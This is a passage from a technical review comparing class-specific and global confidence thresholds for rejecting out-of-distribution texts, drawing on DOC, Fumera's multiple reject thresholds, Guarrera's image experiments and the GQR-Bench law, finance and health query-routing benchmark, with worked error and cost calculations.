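where c_max is the largest of the averages, which keeps the results from being negative, and Z makes them sum to 1. The highest p̃ₖ replaces the usual confidence.

In the two-class example, the averages are 0.98 for A and 0.80 for B, so c_max is 0.98 and Z is 1.18. The OOD text assigned to A at 0.85 gets an adjusted confidence of 0.85/1.18 = 0.72. The OOD text assigned to B at 0.80 gets 0.98/1.18 = 0.83, the same as a typical A text. Before the adjustment, the text assigned to A had the higher confidence.

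This turns out to be another way of setting separate thresholds. The original probabilities sum to 1, so Z is the same for every text. Requiring an adjusted confidence of at least T is therefore the same as requiring at least one class to satisfy

pₖ ≥ cₖ + d, where d = T × Z − c_max.

Each class's threshold is its average confidence plus an offset d, which is the same for every class and usually negative. In the example, d = −0.13 gives thresholds of 0.85 for A and 0.67 for B. These reject 5 percent of ID texts overall, as a global threshold of 0.67 does, but they also reject OOD texts assigned to A with confidence between 0.67 and 0.85. A single offset doesn't account for differences in spread. A's threshold could be stricter because its scores are tightly bunched. B's scores are widely spread, and all the false rejections still come from B.

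The averages come from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which uses them to find mislabelled training examples. If a text labelled law has a finance probability at or above the average for finance texts, the method counts it as a likely finance text. When several classes reach their averages, it picks the most probable from those classes only. In the DOC example above, where only finance reached its threshold, this rule would assign the text to finance. The averages would be far too strict as rejection thresholds, since they would reject about half of B's texts in the two-class example.

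Northcutt and colleagues compute the averages from out-of-sample probabilities, for example by cross-validation, where a model scores only texts it was not trained on. Tkachenko and colleagues use predictions on the training data. This is less safe, because a classifier that fits its training texts almost perfectly will have averages close to 1 for every class, and the adjustment will then do almost nothing.

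### When the probabilities are wrong

An older argument for separate thresholds concerns misclassified inputs rather than OOD ones. Chow's rule uses a single threshold, which is optimal if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, argue that several thresholds can do better when they are not.

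Suppose the classifier should reject any text whose true chance of being classified correctly is below 0.8, but it overstates the probability of class A and understates that of class B.

| True chance that the prediction is right | Confidence if it predicts A | Confidence if it predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the stated confidence accepts A predictions that are right only 70 percent of the time and rejects B predictions that are right 80 percent of the time. Raising it to 0.9 fixes the problem for A but rejects B predictions that are right 90 percent of the time. With thresholds of 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, the classifier makes the right decision in every row. Separate thresholds work here because confidence rises with the true chance of being right within each class. If the classifier ranked texts wrongly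 within a class, no threshold for that class could correct the ranking.

Fumera and colleagues state that for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives accuracy equal to or higher than Chow's rule. Matching Chow's rule is trivial, because the thresholds can all be the same, but finding better ones is harder. Their search starts with thresholds so low that they reject nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when it can't improve accuracy without exceeding the allowed rejection rate. This doesn't guarantee the best thresholds. In their experiment with optical and radar images of farmland, they also chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

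Their argument supports a stricter threshold for a class only when the classifier is overconfident about it. But the Gaussian fit and the 95 percent rule raise the threshold for any class with high scores, even if those scores are accurate. If the probabilities in the first two-class example are accurate, a prediction of A at 0.93 is right 93 percent of the time, and a prediction of B at 0.65 is right 65 percent of the time. Thresholds of 0.95 for A and 0.64 for B reject the first prediction and accept the second, which makes sense only for catching OOD text or keeping false rejection rates similar across classes, not for avoiding misclassification.

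### The cost of small classes

Each separate threshold depends on fewer texts than a global one. If a developer sets a threshold to reject a share r of texts using n validation texts, the standard error of the share it rejects in use is roughly

√(r × (1 − r) / n).

For a target of 5 percent, this gives:

| Validation texts | Standard error of the rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points |
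| 500 | 1.0 point |
| 3,000 | 0.4 points |

With 150 classes and 20 validation texts per class, a global threshold uses all 3,000 texts, while each per-class threshold uses only 20. Suppose all 150 classes have exactly the same distribution of confidence, so separate thresholds have nothing to correct. With the plain 95 percent rule, about 59 of the classes would still reject more than 10 percent of their own texts, and about 10 would reject more than 20 percent. Other classes would, by chance, get thresholds that are too low and accept more OOD text.

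Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to set a meaningful threshold for a class with very few samples. Their results probably understate this problem, because they appear to have set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure acceptance rates. With separate thresholds, a classifier of ten kinds of photograph had acceptance rates between 94.9 and 95.0 percent for every class. The test collection has 1,000 images per class, so rates on new images should vary by about 0.7 points by chance alone.

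The average-confidence adjustment is less sensitive to small class sizes, because averages are more stable than cut-offs near the bottom of a distribution. For 20 texts with bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.02 for the average and 0.05 for the 5 percent cut-off. The adjustment also needs only one offset, which a developer can set using pooled validation texts from all classes.

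Another option is to guarantee only the average of the classes' coverage rates, where a class's coverage is the share of its texts whose label set contains the true label. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) gives a method for this looser target, in which each class counts equally, however rare it is. Three classes with coverage of 99, 97 and 89 percent would meet a target of 95 percent, though the third would miss it by itself. The method can also guarantee a weighted average of the coverage rates of groups of classes. A simpler option is to use the global threshold for any class with fewer than, say, 100 validation texts and compute separate thresholds only for the rest.

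## Do class-specific thresholds beat a well-chosen global one?

Class-specific thresholds reject out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs about as well as a carefully chosen global one, though most of the evidence for this comes from images and citation networks, not free text. They usually beat a global threshold of 0.5, but that is a weak test because 0.5 is a default, not a value chosen to suit the data. Their one clear advantage is that they spread false rejections more evenly across the classes.

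### DOC against a threshold of 0.5

Shu and colleagues compared DOC's fitted thresholds with DOC using a threshold of 0.5 for every class. They tested both on 20 Newsgroups, which has about 1,000 posts on each of 20 topics, and on a collection of Amazon reviews, which has 1,000 reviews for each of 50 kinds of product. The task on the reviews is to identify the kind of product. They trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and tested on all of them, so every document from an untrained class was OOD. The table gives macro-F1, with rejection counted as one more class.

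| Collection | Classes known | Threshold of 0.5 | Fitted thresholds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 25% | 75.9 | 82.3 | +6.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 50% | 84.0 | 85.2 | +1.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 75% | 87.4 | 86.2 | −1.2 |
| Product reviews | 25% | 51.1 | 61.2 | +10.1 |
| Product reviews | 50% | 63.6 | 64.8 | +1.2 |
| Product reviews | 75% | 66.2 | 66.6 | +0.4 |

DOC's fitted per-class thresholds beat a global threshold of 0.5 in five of the six settings. But DOC's formula never sets a threshold below 0.5, so its thresholds reject every document that the global one rejects, and usually some more. The gain could come entirely from this extra strictness rather than from treating the classes separately.

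The pattern of results fits that explanation. With a quarter of the classes known, about three quarters of the test documents are OOD, so a stricter threshold can remove many false acceptances. With three quarters known, only about a quarter are OOD, and wrongly rejecting documents from known classes matters more. Shu and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which the fitted thresholds lower recall on the known classes somewhat but raise precision.

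A stricter global threshold can produce the same pattern. Suppose a collection has 20 classes with 300 test documents each, the classifier never confuses two known classes, and the OOD documents it accepts are spread evenly over the known ones. Suppose also that raising the global threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the false rejection rate from 3 to 10 percent and cuts the false acceptance rate from 30 to 15 percent. Macro-F1 then rises from 70.0 to 78.9 with 5 known classes but falls from 92.8 to 91.5 with 15. These changes resemble DOC's on 20 Newsgroups, even though all the classes in this example behave the same way.

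A fairer comparison would set the global threshold from the same information DOC uses, by applying the Gaussian fit to the outputs of all the classes together. In the previous section's example, DOC gave three classes thresholds of 0.94, 0.70 and 0.50. If those classes were equally large, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.13, which gives a global threshold of 0.61. Shu and colleagues do not report testing a global threshold set this way, or any global threshold above 0.5.

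Lin and Xu's results have the same weakness. DOC's thresholds greatly improved the detection of unknown intents from softmax outputs, but Lin and Xu compared them with only one global threshold, 0.5.

### Product descriptions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification*, reran DOC on Amazon product descriptions. They took 100 product categories, with 100 training products and 50 test products in each, and trained on 25, 50 or 75 of the categories. They used three networks:

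- a convolutional network, as in the original DOC;
- an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence;
- DOC's output layers on top of an encoder that they had already trained on 1,000 other product categories.

For each network, they compared fitted thresholds with 0.5 on exactly the same trained models. Any difference therefore comes from the thresholds alone.

Xu and colleagues don't give separate scores for rejection and for the known categories, but it is possible to work them out from the two averages they do report. Weighted F1, unlike macro-F1, weights each class by its number of test products. With 25 known categories, rejection counts for 1/26 of macro-F1 but for 75 percent of weighted F1. If R is the F1 score for rejection and K is the average F1 score of the known categories, then

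macro-F1 = (R + 25K) / 26

weighted F1 = 0.75R + 0.25K.

For the convolutional network with a threshold of 0.5, macro-F1 is 55.04 and weighted F1 is 53.25, so R is 52.6 and K is 55.1. The table gives R and K for every setting, with the score at 0.5 first and the score with fitted thresholds second.

| Network | Known categories | F1 for rejection | Average F1 of known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
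| Convolutional | 25 | 52.6 / 88.9 | 55.1 / 76.3 |
| Convolutional | 50 | 64.0 / 82.9 | 77.2 / 83.8 |
| Convolutional | 75 | 62.8 / 72.7 | 87.3 / 88.1 |
| LSTM | 25 | 58.0 / 83.8 | 57.6 / 70.0 |
| LSTM | 50 | 63.0 / 75.5 | 75.9 / 79.5 |
| LSTM | 75 | 56.4 / 65.4 | 84.9 / 85.7 |
| Pre-trained encoder | 25 | 85.7 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 80.4 |
| Pre-trained encoder | 50 | 80.6 / 84.2 | 84.4 / 85.3 |
| Pre-trained encoder | 75 | 69.6 / 71.0 | 88.6 / 88.1 |

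Rejection improved in all nine settings, by between 1 and 36 points. Xu and colleagues warn that the fitted thresholds may do worse on the known classes, but the F1 score of those classes fell only once, by 0.4 points. The thresholds may still have rejected many genuine products, because F1 combines precision and recall. A category's score can rise even when some of its own products are rejected, if fewer OOD products are assigned to it.

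Fitting class-specific thresholds helped less with a better network. With 25 known categories, it raised macro-F1 by 22 points for the convolutional network and by 6 for the pre-trained encoder. Switching from the convolutional network to the pre-trained encoder while keeping a global threshold of 0.5 raised macro-F1 by 20 points, almost as much as fitting thresholds for the convolutional network. Like the original DOC experiment, this one did not compare the fitted thresholds with a global threshold stricter than 0.5.

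Xu and colleagues also built L2AC, a classifier that uses a threshold of 0.5 for every class. For each known category, it finds the five examples most similar to the new product and estimates the probability that the product belongs with them. They trained it on 900 categories that were not in the test, using both products that belonged to a category and products that didn't. With 25, 50 and 75 known categories, its macro-F1 was 86.5, 86.0 and 88.1, compared with 80.8, 85.3 and 87.9 for DOC with the pre-trained encoder and fitted thresholds. The two systems differ in much more than their thresholds, so this isn't a test of one threshold against many. It does show that a single threshold of 0.5 can work well when training has given that value a similar meaning for every class.

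### Citation graphs and a threshold of 0.75

Galke, Vagliano and colleagues (2023) tried a higher global threshold in *Lifelong Learning on Evolving Graphs Under the Constraints of Imbalanced Classes*. Šléher and colleagues cite this study to support using one global threshold in their routing benchmark. However, the 2023 study classifies nodes in citation graphs, not free text. Each node is a research paper, and its class is the conference or journal that published it. The classifier, a graph neural network called GraphSAGE, combines the words in a paper's title with those of the papers linked to it by citations.

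The smaller dataset, DBLP-easy, has 45,407 papers from 12 venues, 4 of which first appear during the test period. DBLP-hard has 198,675 papers from 73 venues, 23 of them new. Some venues publish far more papers than others. Galke and colleagues trained on papers published up to a given year and tested on the next year's papers. Papers from venues that were new that year counted as OOD and made up only a small part of each year's papers.

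They measured rejection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. If TP is the number of OOD items rejected, FN the number of OOD items accepted, FP the number of in-distribution (ID) items rejected and TN the number of ID items accepted, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A router that rejects 70 of 100 OOD texts and 30 of 300 ID texts scores (70 × 270 − 30 × 30) / 30,000 = 0.60.

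The table compares three settings that all use gDOC, which gives rare classes more weight in the training loss. In all three, each year's model starts from the previous year's. The middle setting is DOC's usual rule, with a multiplier of 3 and a minimum of 0.5.

| Dataset | Years of past data | Global 0.5 | Fitted, minimum 0.5 | Global 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-easy | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
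| DBLP-easy | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| DBLP-easy | 6 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| DBLP-easy | All | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DBLP-hard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| DBLP-hard | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| DBLP-hard | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DBLP-hard | All | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Galke and colleagues also ran each setting with a new model trained from scratch every year. Across all 16 comparisons, the global threshold of 0.75 scored higher than the fitted thresholds in 11 and the same in 5.

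The global threshold did better here, but the fitted class-specific thresholds hardly differed from one another. Galke and colleagues note that the outputs varied so much that the threshold effectively never rose above the minimum of 0.5. The table therefore mostly compares a threshold of 0.5 with one of 0.75.

In a further, more relevant test, they removed the minimum, which lets the thresholds differ between classes, and tried several multipliers. Detection was best with a multiplier of 1, where a class with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets a threshold of 0.7 and one with 0.2 gets 0.8. A minimum of 0.75 still did better, whatever the multiplier. This is some evidence against separate thresholds, at least when DOC's formula produces them.

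It isn't clear that anyone could have picked 0.75 in advance. Galke and colleagues tuned the learning rate for classification accuracy on DBLP-easy, but describe no separate data for choosing the threshold. They appear to have found 0.75 was best by comparing scores on the test years, which a developer without OOD examples can't do. The value worked on both datasets, but DBLP-easy is a subset of DBLP-hard, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

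The scores are also all very low, at most 0.10, and on DBLP-hard the classifier put only 36 to 44 percent of the known papers in the right venue. Differences of 0.01 to 0.04 between such weak detectors are poor evidence of how the thresholds would compare on a text classifier that is right 95 percent of the time. A more accurate classifier would probably have outputs closer to 1, so DOC's formula would give it thresholds that differ between classes.

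Weighting the loss made a much bigger difference than the choice of thresholds. On DBLP-hard with one year of past data, weighting raised macro-F1 from 0.01 to 0.13. Switching among the three threshold settings left macro-F1 at 0.13.

Hoffmann and colleagues got the opposite result from similar data because they used a different global threshold. With fitted class thresholds, the share of papers correctly labelled as known or OOD was 0.466 on the Cora collection, 0.460 on CiteSeer and 0.413 on PubMed, which is 0.08 to 0.32 higher than with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the OOD score. On DBLP-hard it was 0.491, compared with 0.017 for the fixed threshold. But the fixed threshold put every paper in the same category, and they call it a rather sub-optimal choice.

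Their result does illustrate a practical benefit of fitting thresholds to data. Someone who doesn't know the scale of a classifier's scores can easily pick a useless threshold, and fitting makes this less likely. A global threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID validation items has the same benefit, but they didn't test one.

### The same false rejection rate for both

Guarrera and colleagues made a fairer comparison, though on images rather than text. They set both kinds of threshold to accept 95 percent of in-distribution images, so neither could do better just by being stricter.

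They tested seven classifiers on a range of OOD image collections. For each classifier, the table gives the result with a global threshold first, then the result with per-class thresholds. "Worst class" is the lowest percentage of ID images accepted in any class, using the top logit as the score.

| Training images | Classes | Worst class, top logit | OOD images accepted, top logit | OOD images accepted, softmax |
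|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 10 | 91.2% / 94.9% | 39% / 42% | 57% / 57% |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet) | 10 | 88.9% / 94.9% | 39% / 39% | 54% / 54% |
| House numbers | 10 | 91.0% / 94.9% | 8% / 8% | 9% / 9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 75.9% / 93.3% | 33% / 35% | 50% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 100 | 83.8% / 93.9% | 73% / 71% | 79% / 77% |
| CIFAR-100 (DenseNet) | 100 | 82.5% / 93.8% | 72% / 69% | 77% / 75% |
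| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.9% / 90.0% | 57% / 65% | 64% / 70% |

Neither kind of threshold was better at rejecting OOD images overall. Averaged over the seven classifiers, per-class thresholds lowered false acceptance from 56 to 55 percent with softmax confidence and raised it from 46 to 47 percent with the top logit. The largest changes were a 10-point drop with softmax confidence on traffic signs and an 8-point rise with the top logit on ImageNet. The ImageNet result may be worse because each of the 1,000 thresholds depended on relatively few images.

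Separate thresholds made more difference for some kinds of OOD image than the averages show. For the first CIFAR-10 classifier, they raised the share of house-number images that softmax accepted from 48 to 56 percent, but lowered it from 52 to 46 percent for one set of scene photographs. Of the 19 OOD collections, false acceptance rose on ten and fell on nine. As in the two-class example in the previous section, the result depends on which classes the classifier assigns the OOD inputs to.

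The gains in evenness were much more consistent. For every classifier, the worst class did better with separate thresholds, and the gap was widest for classifiers with many classes. With some other scores, a global threshold gave even more uneven results. When Guarrera and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data, a global threshold accepted 95 percent of traffic signs overall but only 0.8 percent of one kind. Separate thresholds accepted at least 93.3 percent of every kind. These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, since the thresholds seem to have been set and tested on the same images.

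Uneven acceptance rates matter more under label shift, when the mix of classes changes. Guarrera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of this, multiplying the number of images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10. Acceptance rates stayed close to 95 percent with class-specific thresholds, but with the global threshold they varied widely between predicted classes and changed from one simulation to the next.

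The effect on the overall false rejection rate depends on which classes grow. In the ImageNet test, the global threshold rejected 27.1 percent of the worst class. If that class grew to 10 percent of all inputs and the false rejection rate for the rest stayed at 5 percent, the overall rate would be 7.2 percent. In a router that covers a thousand topics, one topic could grow that much after a news event.

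Guarrera and colleagues also argue that a global threshold is risky because small errors in setting it can change the results a lot. They moved the global threshold by random amounts and found that it often accepted more OOD images than the separate thresholds did. But they left the separate thresholds unchanged, and moving any threshold changes how strict it is. A looser global threshold accepts more OOD images but rejects fewer ID ones, so this test doesn't show that separate thresholds give a better trade-off.

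### Comparing at every level of strictness

Comparing AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, also avoids relying on an arbitrary global threshold. Tkachenko and colleagues did this with their adjustment for each class's average confidence. One threshold on the adjusted score amounts to a separate threshold for each class, so the change in AUROC after the adjustment shows how separate thresholds compare with a global one across all levels of strictness.

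They trained image classifiers and tested them on equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. They paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. They also trained on classes of unequal size, because this can bias a classifier towards some classes. In most of these training sets, four classes had 22 percent of the images each and the other six had 2 percent each.

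Tkachenko and colleagues report a clear improvement for many of the pairs, which implies that some improved little or not at all. This is the best evidence that class-specific adjustment can improve detection rather than just make a threshold stricter. The evidence is limited because the pairs come from only four image collections and the results appear on the blog of the company behind cleanlab, a software library that includes the adjustment.

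In Khosla and Gangadharaiah's comparison on text, a single threshold on Mahalanobis distance did about as well as or better than ADB, which uses a separate boundary for each class. This favours a global threshold, but they chose theirs using OOD validation texts, and the two methods differ in more than the number of thresholds. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a global threshold is better for softmax or sigmoid confidence.

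### Overall accuracy and evenness across classes

Separate thresholds can treat the classes more evenly even when they don't reject more OOD inputs. For the second CIFAR-10 classifier in the table above, both kinds of threshold accepted 39 percent of OOD images using the top logit, but separate thresholds raised the worst class's acceptance rate from 88.9 to 94.9 percent.

A developer can test the first question on their own text classifier if they have some OOD texts:

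1. Set the global threshold and the separate thresholds on the same ID validation texts, so that both reject the same share overall.
2. Check on fresh ID texts that the two false rejection rates still match. If they don't, one side may win only because it is stricter.
3. Run both on the same OOD texts, and look at the texts on which they disagree.

Suppose there are 1,000 OOD texts and the two kinds of threshold make the same decision on 940 of them. Of the other 60, class-specific thresholds reject 35 and the global threshold rejects 25. The false acceptance rates differ by one percentage point, but if neither kind were better, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. A split of 45 to 15 would be a three-point difference, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 1,000 tests. With only 100 OOD texts, the two might disagree on about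 six, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

A developer can test how evenly the router rejects ID texts across classes without any OOD text, by counting the rejections in each class on labelled ID texts that weren't used to set the thresholds. If a global threshold rejects 12 percent of finance questions and 1 percent of health questions, separate thresholds can bring the two rates closer together, whether or not they catch more OOD text. If the rates are already 4 and 6 percent, and each class has only a few dozen validation texts, separate thresholds could easily make the rates less even.

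## A worked case: routing law, finance and health queries

In 2025, Šléher and colleagues built GQR-Bench, the Guarded Query Routing Benchmark, to compare ways of routing law, finance and health questions. One of their routers combines binary cross-entropy (BCE) with a single global threshold, and they report its results at three settings.

### The texts and the score

The in-distribution (ID) texts come from three existing collections, one each for law, finance and health. Together they supply 28,800 training texts, 7,200 validation texts and 9,000 test texts, split almost equally among the domains.

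The out-of-distribution (OOD) texts come from seven other collections, used only in the final test. Five contain abusive text, including one in Danish and one in Slovak. The other two contain harmless questions, on general topics and on machine learning. The seven collections hold 13,457 texts, 84 percent of them from the five abusive collections.

The main measure, the GQR-Score, is the harmonic mean of ID accuracy and OOD accuracy (the share of OOD texts rejected):

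GQR-Score = 2 × ID accuracy × OOD accuracy / (ID accuracy + OOD accuracy).

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance between the two measures. A router that scores 90 percent on both ID and OOD texts has a harmonic mean of 90 percent. One that scores 99 percent on ID texts and 20 percent on OOD texts has a harmonic mean of 33 percent, although its ordinary average is 59.5 percent.

OOD accuracy is the unweighted average of the rates for the seven collections. The 128 machine-learning questions therefore count as much as the 5,935 posts from HateXplain, a hate-speech collection, so each question has the weight of about 46 posts.

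### WideMLP at three thresholds

WideMLP is a small neural network that treats a text as a bag of words, which means that it uses the words but not their order. "The tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant" look the same to it. It classifies a text in two steps:

1. Look up a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and combine the vectors into one, giving more weight to tokens that occur in few documents. The combined vector forms the network's only hidden layer.
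2. Compute one logit per domain from this layer and convert each to a probability with a sigmoid.

*Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (Galke and Scherp, 2021) introduced the network and trained it with ordinary cross-entropy. Šléher and colleagues switched to binary cross-entropy (BCE) to avoid softmax's overconfidence. Their router rejects a text when all three probabilities are below the threshold. They used one threshold for all domains, citing the citation-graph study by Galke and colleagues discussed in the previous section.

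The table gives the percentage of each OOD collection that each of four routers rejected. BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, also used BCE and a threshold. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, was prompted to choose among law, finance, health and "other".

| OOD texts | Number | WideMLP, 0.75 | WideMLP, 0.90 | WideMLP, 0.99 | BERT, 0.99 | ModernBERT, 0.99 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
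| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 3,214 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 93.8 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 94.4 |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 860 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.5 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 93.6 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 5,935 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 91.0 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 98.0 |
| Abusive text in Danish | 329 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 25.8 | 10.3 | 95.7 |
| Abusive text in Slovak | 959 | 47.3 | 56.9 | 80.6 | 30.9 | 2.5 | 97.6 |
| General questions | 2,032 | 92.9 | 95.6 | 99.2 | 7.3 | 62.3 | 90.6 |
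| Machine-learning questions | 128 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.1 |
| **OOD accuracy** | | 73.33 | 80.39 | 91.25 | 19.80 | 19.74 | 88.00 |
| **ID accuracy** | | 93.67 | 90.91 | 84.49 | 99.90 | 99.94 | 95.66 |
| **GQR-Score** | | 82.26 | 85.33 | 87.74 | 33.05 | 32.97 | 91.67 |

Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 increased OOD accuracy by 17.9 points and lowered ID accuracy by 9.2. Raising the threshold doesn't change which domain the model predicts, so all the extra ID errors are valid queries that the router sent to the right domain at 0.75 but rejected at 0.99.

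Most of the improvement came from the second step, which raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. In probability, that step is smaller than the first (0.75 to 0.90), but it is about twice as large in logits, where the three thresholds are 1.1, 2.2 and 4.6.

The share of Slovak texts rejected rose the most, from 47 to 81 percent. These texts may have been hard to reject because a model trained on English splits Slovak words into short fragments that also occur in English text. Galke and Scherp's version used BERT's English word pieces, but nobody has tested whether this splitting explains the Slovak result.

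### BERT's high accuracy and low rejection

BERT and ModernBERT sent at least 99.9 percent of ID texts to the right domain but accepted about four fifths of the OOD texts. Neither rejected any machine-learning questions. Since WideMLP was also trained with BCE, the loss alone can't explain the difference.

The threshold of 0.99 was much less strict for BERT than for WideMLP. BERT rejected at most 0.1 percent of its ID test texts, while WideMLP rejected or misrouted 15.5 percent. A fairer test would give each model a threshold that rejects the same share of ID validation texts, such as 5 percent. For BERT, that threshold would be well above 0.99. Šléher and colleagues report only the 0.99 setting for both encoders and no AUROC, so it is unclear whether BERT ranks OOD texts poorly or just needs a higher threshold.

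If the ranking is also poor, there are several possible reasons, none of them tested on this benchmark:

- **The domains are easy to tell apart.** Each comes from a single source, so a powerful encoder could separate them by format or style without learning much about law, finance or health. An OOD text in a similar style would then get a high probability.
- **Fine-tuning damaged useful features.** *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) proposes this explanation in its title. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) similarly describes pre-trained language models as near perfect for out-of-domain detection.
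- **Three classes require few distinctions.** Rafe and Das's fine-tuned BERT ranked OOD queries well on CLINC150, where it had to distinguish 150 intents. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always ruin the ranking.

One result from GQR-Bench fits the second explanation. Šléher and colleagues also trained support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a boundary, on sentence embeddings from a small pre-trained model called BGE. This router's ID accuracy was 99.42 percent, close to BERT's, but it rejected far more OOD texts than BERT (71.15 percent), for a score of 82.94. The two routers differ in encoder, classifier and rejection rule, so fine-tuning is only one possible reason for the gap. Another of their routers used a different sentence encoder that was fine-tuned, and it still rejected 59.60 percent of OOD texts, three times BERT's share.

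### Language models and speed

Llama-3.1-8B had the best score in the 2025 test, 91.67, just ahead of GPT-4o-mini's 91.61. WideMLP with a threshold of 0.99 scored about four points lower than Llama, although its OOD accuracy was higher, at 91.25 percent compared with 88.00.

WideMLP's lead in OOD accuracy depends entirely on the machine-learning questions. Llama accepted 69 of the 128, which pulled down its average. Without those questions, Llama's OOD accuracy would be 95.0 percent and WideMLP's 90.8. Weighting every OOD text equally would also put Llama ahead, by 95.2 to 92.3 percent, and would widen the gap in GQR-Score from 3.9 to 7.2 points.

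WideMLP's advantage is speed. The table gives the average time for one query sent by itself.

| Router | Time per query | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (bag of words) | 0.09 ms | 80.12 |
| SVM on BGE embeddings | 1.52 ms | 82.94 |
| BERT, 0.99 | 3.47 ms | 33.05 |
| WideMLP, 0.99 | 3.59 ms | 87.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.75 ms | 91.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 666.80 ms | 91.61 |

Šléher and colleagues measured WideMLP as about 17 times faster than Llama, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude faster. When the routers processed queries in batches of 32, it was about 8 times faster. The gap with GPT-4o-mini was larger, but it includes the time to reach a remote server.

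Later models have widened the gap in accuracy. In July 2026, Šléher and colleagues tested 22 open-weight language models on GQR-Bench. With a plain instruction, Gemma 3 27B scored 96.01, with 94.69 percent ID accuracy and 97.37 percent OOD accuracy. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B scored 93.81 and took about 20 milliseconds per query, less than six times as long as WideMLP. The three best models scored within 0.44 points of each other. Šléher and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark saturates once a model is capable enough.

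The prompt can still change the result considerably. Adding a few worked examples raised Qwen3.5 9B's score from 94.55 to 95.74 but lowered Qwen3.5 2B's from 90.58 to 70.43. The smaller model's OOD accuracy dropped from 91 to 56 percent. The examples came from the benchmark's training samples. If those were all ID texts, no example showed a rejection, which could explain the drop. All these results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

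The 2026 study reuses WideMLP's score of 87.74 and tests no new threshold, so it shows that language models have improved but adds nothing about how to set a classifier's threshold.

A developer could also combine the two kinds of router. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system that uses a fine-tuned language model only when a faster classifier's predictions are uncertain. Suppose WideMLP, with a threshold of 0.99, handled the law, finance and health queries it accepted and passed the rest to Llama. If 5 percent of queries were OOD, at most 19 percent would reach Llama, and the average time would be about 16 milliseconds. The accuracy of this combination on GQR-Bench is unknown.

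### The cost for 10,000 queries

The GQR-Score does not account for how common OOD texts are in use. Suppose a router receives 10,000 queries, 5 percent of them OOD, and has the same error rates as in the benchmark. The next table counts the valid queries that fail (the router rejects them or sends them to the wrong chatbot) and the strays (OOD queries that it accepts).

| Router | Valid queries failed (of 9,500) | Strays accepted (of 500) | Total errors |
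|---|---|---|---|
| WideMLP, 0.75 | 601 | 133 | 734 |
| WideMLP, 0.90 | 864 | 98 | 962 |
| WideMLP, 0.99 | 1,473 | 44 | 1,517 |
| BERT, 0.99 | 10 | 401 | 411 |
| SVM on BGE embeddings | 55 | 144 | 199 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 412 | 60 | 472 |

Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 blocks about 90 more out-of-distribution queries but causes about 870 more valid queries to fail. The change is worthwhile only if accepting an out-of-distribution query is at least about ten times as harmful as failing a valid one (872/89.6 = 9.7).

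At exactly that ratio, the middle setting is better than both. Going from 0.75 to 0.90 fails 7.4 valid queries for each extra stray it stops, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 fails 11.2. The best of the three thresholds is therefore:

- 0.75 if a stray costs less than 7.4 times as much as a failed query;
- 0.90 if it costs between 7.4 and 11.2 times as much;
- 0.99 if it costs more than that.

These limits fall quickly as OOD queries become more common. If 1 percent of queries are OOD, moving from 0.75 to 0.99 is worthwhile only if a stray is at least 51 times as bad as a failed query. At 20 percent, the ratio falls to 2.1, and at 34 percent, the move is worthwhile even if the two are equally bad.

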